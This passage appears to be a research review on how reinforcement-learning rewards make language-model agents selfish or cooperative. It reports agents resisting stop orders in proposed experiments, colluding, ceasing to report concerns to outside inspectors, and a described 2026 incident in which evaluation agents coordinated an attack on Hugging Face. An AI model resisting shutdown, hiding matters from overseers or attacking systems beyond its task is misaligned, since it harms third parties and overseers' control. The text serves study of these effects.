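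Other released Olmo models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on math, code, instruction following or general tasks. Comparing them with the base model would show what reinforcement learning does without SFT or DPO. If self-preservation fell in all of them, the Think model's later decline would be less likely to depend on its earlier fine-tuning. If it fell only in some, the effect of reinforcement learning would depend on the type of task.

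None of those models had to choose between finishing a task and stopping when told to. To test whether reward can select for self-preservation, researchers would have to train three copies of one checkpoint on long tasks. The first copy would sometimes be ordered to stop and would lose its reward for the task if it did. The second would get the same orders but receive full reward for stopping promptly. The third would never be ordered to stop, which would show whether practice on long tasks is enough to teach resistance. Researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because small differences between runs can look like effects of training. If resistance grew only in the first copy, and that copy also resisted being replaced, a situation it had never practiced, that would be direct evidence that reward can select for self-preservation.

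## Whether training for selfish or cooperative play spreads to other behavior

Researchers have trained models to play games using rewards that count only the model's own points, and using rewards that a whole team shares. Selfish rewards often produce selfish play in the game itself. There is much less evidence that selfishness or cooperation learned in a game carries over to other situations.

### Learning to defect

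In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning to maximize its payoff in repeated games against a cooperative opponent learned to defect. The model then took three tests it hadn't trained on. One was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Another measured social value orientation, which is how a player weighs its own payoff against someone else's. The third was a narcissism questionnaire covering both the wish for admiration and hostility toward rivals. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.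 The abstract reports the direction of this change but not its size.

Training against an opponent who never retaliates teaches a model that selfishness carries no penalty. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, who copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns only 14, while constant cooperation still earns 30.

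The dictator game resembles the training task, since the model chooses how many points to take in both. The questionnaire differs more from the training task, but it only records how the model describes itself. A person's narcissism score is useful because it helps predict how that person treats others, and researchers would have to show that a model's score does too. Training may instead have taught the model to play a selfish character, which would also produce narcissistic answers.

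Researchers could test whose interests the model had learned to favor by asking it to choose on behalf of a player named Anna. If it took more for Anna too, training would have taught it to maximize the points of whichever player it acts for. They could also train a second copy to maximize its opponent's payoff, to see whether training on this game changes the questionnaire answers regardless of whose payoff the model maximizes.

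The effects of narrow training don't always spread to other behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit grading flaws during reinforcement learning. They sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but didn't become misaligned more broadly.

### Exploiting a copy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on three games, rewarding each player for its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, they removed the game's name and called the actions A and B so the models couldn't just recall advice about it. In all three games, average rewards settled at the level greedy players get. The trained agents could also exploit leading commercial models.

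One of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows how players lose points by being greedy. Two players divide coins that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Neither knows at first who values them more, but they can exchange messages. Splitting two coins evenly produces 11 points in total, while giving both to the player who values them more produces 20. The players swap positions often enough that both would score higher over time if they told the truth and took turns.

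Both players ran on the same weights and differed only in the role the prompt gave them, so the model learned to be greedy toward its own copies. Sharing weights gave a player no reason to help the other, because training credited each player only with its own points.

Rewarding an agent for its own payoff doesn't have to make it selfish, though. Piche and colleagues also used a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes the other player's response into account. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average. Leaving out discounting, the method reinforces an action according to

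own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own past advantages.

Training also reinforces actions that help the partner if the game has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat. They still pursued their own payoff, but cooperated with cooperative partners and resisted greedy ones.

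### Calculated greed

Models may also become less cooperative as they reason more. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models a public goods game in which each of four players keeps points or contributes them to a pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players. If each player starts with 100 points, a contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, but everyone ends with 200 if all four contribute all their points.

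The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round games.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same model with extended thinking | 99 → 93 |

The models in each of the first three pairs differ in training as well as reasoning. The Claude pair compares a single model with reasoning switched off and on, and its contributions barely changed. Much of the decline in the other families could therefore come from how developers trained the reasoning models.

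Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps, without further training. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one set ended with the instruction to "ensure self-interest". This kind of reasoning may lower cooperation because it is based on the assumption that the player's own points are what matters.

After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by contributing less, but the GPT-4o agents' contributions declined over the rounds. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

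*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about training because it compares checkpoints within seven model families. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Seeing more history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later preference or reward training. Most of the change therefore appeared before preference or reward training.

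Models may cooperate less after training partly because they understand the games better. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, base models cooperated 53–54% of the time on average, close to random choice, whether cooperating helped others a lot or hardly at all. After SFT or later training, they cooperated 9–16% of the time.

### Repeated rewards after training

An agent that keeps a record of its rewards can change its behavior without any change to its weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool for math. They then gave the models easy problems that rarely needed the tool, kept the results in the prompt, and tested the models on hard problems.

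The agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. It earned 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised its expected score only if the tool increased the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 percentage points on a hard one.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
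|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| After DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The figures compare each model before and after five rounds of the easy problems. The models' choices earned less of the test's own reward afterward, although Han and colleagues describe the change as a drift toward self-interest. Going by the figures, the average payoff on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 points to 2.0 for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The model overgeneralized from easy problems, which is different from caring more about its own reward.

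A second experiment fits the idea of self-interest better. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough others joined and by 0.8 if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. On average, colluding increased an agent's capital only if it was more likely to succeed than fail.

When four agents were enough for collusion to succeed, Qwen3-8B colluded 76.8% of the time at first. DPO against collusion reduced this to 57.1% and reinforcement learning to 35.7%, but both rates rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When collusion needed six or eight agents, they colluded less after early failures. The agents imitated whatever had succeeded, and the experiment doesn't show that they became more selfish in other tasks.

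### Red agents and blue agents

Language models learn about groups and loyalty from human writing. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, avoided this by training agents from random weights. Eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network, moved around a simulated world and collected resources. When two agents interacted, they received more reward if they had collected similar resources. Each agent learned only from its own reward, and color had no effect on rewards.

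The agents spent some episodes only with their own color and others in mixed groups. To measure bias, the researchers placed a copy that was no longer learning in front of one red and one blue agent and recorded which it approached. Both red and blue agents favored their own color.

The conditions show where the bias came from:

- It was strongest when the two colors never met, and weaker the more they mixed.
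- It was smaller when the two colors looked more alike.
- It stayed very high when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact.
- It disappeared when the layout made agents interact mostly with the other color.
- Among agents that had some rewarding contact with the other color, it faded as training continued.

Early in training, a red agent has many chances to learn that approaching red figures earns reward, and fewer chances to learn this about blue ones. It therefore approaches red figures more readily until it has enough experience with both. Favoring red earns no extra reward, so further training gives the agent no incentive to keep doing it.

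Limited experience also made it harder to tell members of the other group apart. In one version, one agent in each group was a bad partner because interacting with it took extra time. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group more reliably than the one in the other group. Runs where this difference was larger also tended to have more group bias, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 in two sets of 13 runs.

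Reward and uneven experience are therefore enough to create favoritism toward a group, without any built-in motive. The agents may not have represented the group as theirs, though. The familiar color was also their own, so they may have favored it only because it was familiar. Researchers could test this by raising a blue agent among red ones. If it preferred red, familiarity would explain the bias.

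A bias can last longer when color carries some information about a partner's quality. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, partners' visible features were correlated with their quality. Most agents never learned to choose partners by their behavior, although this would have earned them more than choosing by color.

### Sharing one reward

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared individual and shared rewards. Four copies of a small Qwen model each received a private number, and the team succeeded if any of them submitted the complete sorted list. The shared reward went to every agent when the team succeeded, while the individual reward went only to agents whose own list was correct.

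Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams trained on individual rewards. An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates. Under individual rewards, agents increasingly waited to read other agents' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. In about 80% of teams trained on the shared reward, each agent learned to broadcast its number once.

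All four agents in a team ran on the same weights, so a habit of sharing would have helped every copy. Individual rewards still weakened that habit, because training didn't credit an agent for helping the others succeed.

In a second task, agents searched a maze for an exit. Individual and shared rewards worked about equally well, because teammates' reports helped each agent find the exit itself. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't test whether the agents became more cooperative in unrelated situations. A high team reward also doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a game where the team scored well while one agent worked and its partner idled.

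In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organization, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent ran on the same weights and received the same credit for the result. To check for wider effects, they then tested ten checkpoints on social dilemmas that weren't part of the training.

The model didn't become steadily more cooperative. In a public goods game, average contributions rose from about 50% at training step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and returned to about 50% at step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97%. In a stag hunt, agents could take a safe reward or try for a larger one that required at least six of the eight to join. The share that tried for the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned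 safety more often but didn't mention self-interest more often, which suggests that they trusted one another less rather than valued themselves more.

In another scenario, an undersea crew of eight was running out of breathing gas, and two had to leave to save the rest. Through step 190, enough agents left in all 270 runs. They were already leaving at step 50, so this doesn't show that the shared reward taught them self-sacrifice. In 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to leave, nobody took their place, and the gas ran out.

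The agents also became less willing to involve people outside the group. In one scenario, they had the power to override a human committee and could report concerns to an independent inspector. No agent used the override in 300 runs. At least one agent filed a report in every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onward. In a second scenario, about a cyberattack, reporting fell from 77% of runs to zero. In a third, about an unsafe product, it fell and then mostly recovered.

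Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents focused on their group because training never rewarded reporting outside it, but they didn't isolate this cause. Training a copy on the same tasks with individual rewards would show whether the shared reward mattered or whether any long training without outside contacts has the same effect.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated their behavior without payment from OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that some agents risked their own results to help the group, including agents that had seen forbidden answers and others near the end of their runs. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice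 rational."

Some observers have guessed that OpenAI trained the agents with a shared reward, which could produce sacrifice. Suppose each solved task earns a reward of 1, and an agent can give up a 30% chance of solving its own task to raise the chances of four teammates by 10 percentage points each. If the agent is rewarded only for its own success, this choice lowers its expected reward by 0.3. If every agent receives the sum of the team's rewards, the same choice raises its expected reward by 0.1, so training would reinforce it.

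The experiments by Jha and colleagues make this guess plausible, since they show that a shared reward can teach agents to do things that help only their teammates. But an agent gives up very little by sending a number, and we can't tell from the incident how OpenAI trained its agents. The agents might instead have been following instructions from others on the message board. In that case, their sacrifices should depend on how forcefully others asked for them, whereas if a shared reward was responsible, they should depend more on how much the group stood to gain.

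### Which self the reward singled out

Whether a reward teaches selfishness or cooperation depends on where training assigns credit, and agents that share weights don't automatically count as one self.

| Training | Whose success counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | One player | The model defected against a cooperative opponent |
| Piche and colleagues, standard method | One player | Copies became greedy toward each other |
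| Köster and colleagues | One agent | Agents temporarily favored the familiar color |
| Jha and colleagues, individual reward | One agent | Copies stopped sharing information |
| Jha and colleagues, shared reward | One team | Copies shared information within the team |
| Zarov and colleagues | One organization | Copies worked together, but cooperation elsewhere was uneven |

None of these rewards counted the success of every copy of a model. Even the shared reward from Jha and colleagues made teams rivals in one respect. For each problem, training compared eight separate teams and reinforced a team's behavior according to

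(team's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose four of the eight teams succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful team scores 1. If one of them helped three more teams succeed, the average would rise to 0.875 and its own score would fall to 0.38. But the teams could not contact one another, so training neither penalized nor rewarded such help. An agent trained this way that helped copies outside its team would be generalizing beyond what it was rewarded for, perhaps because it already saw those copies as part of itself.
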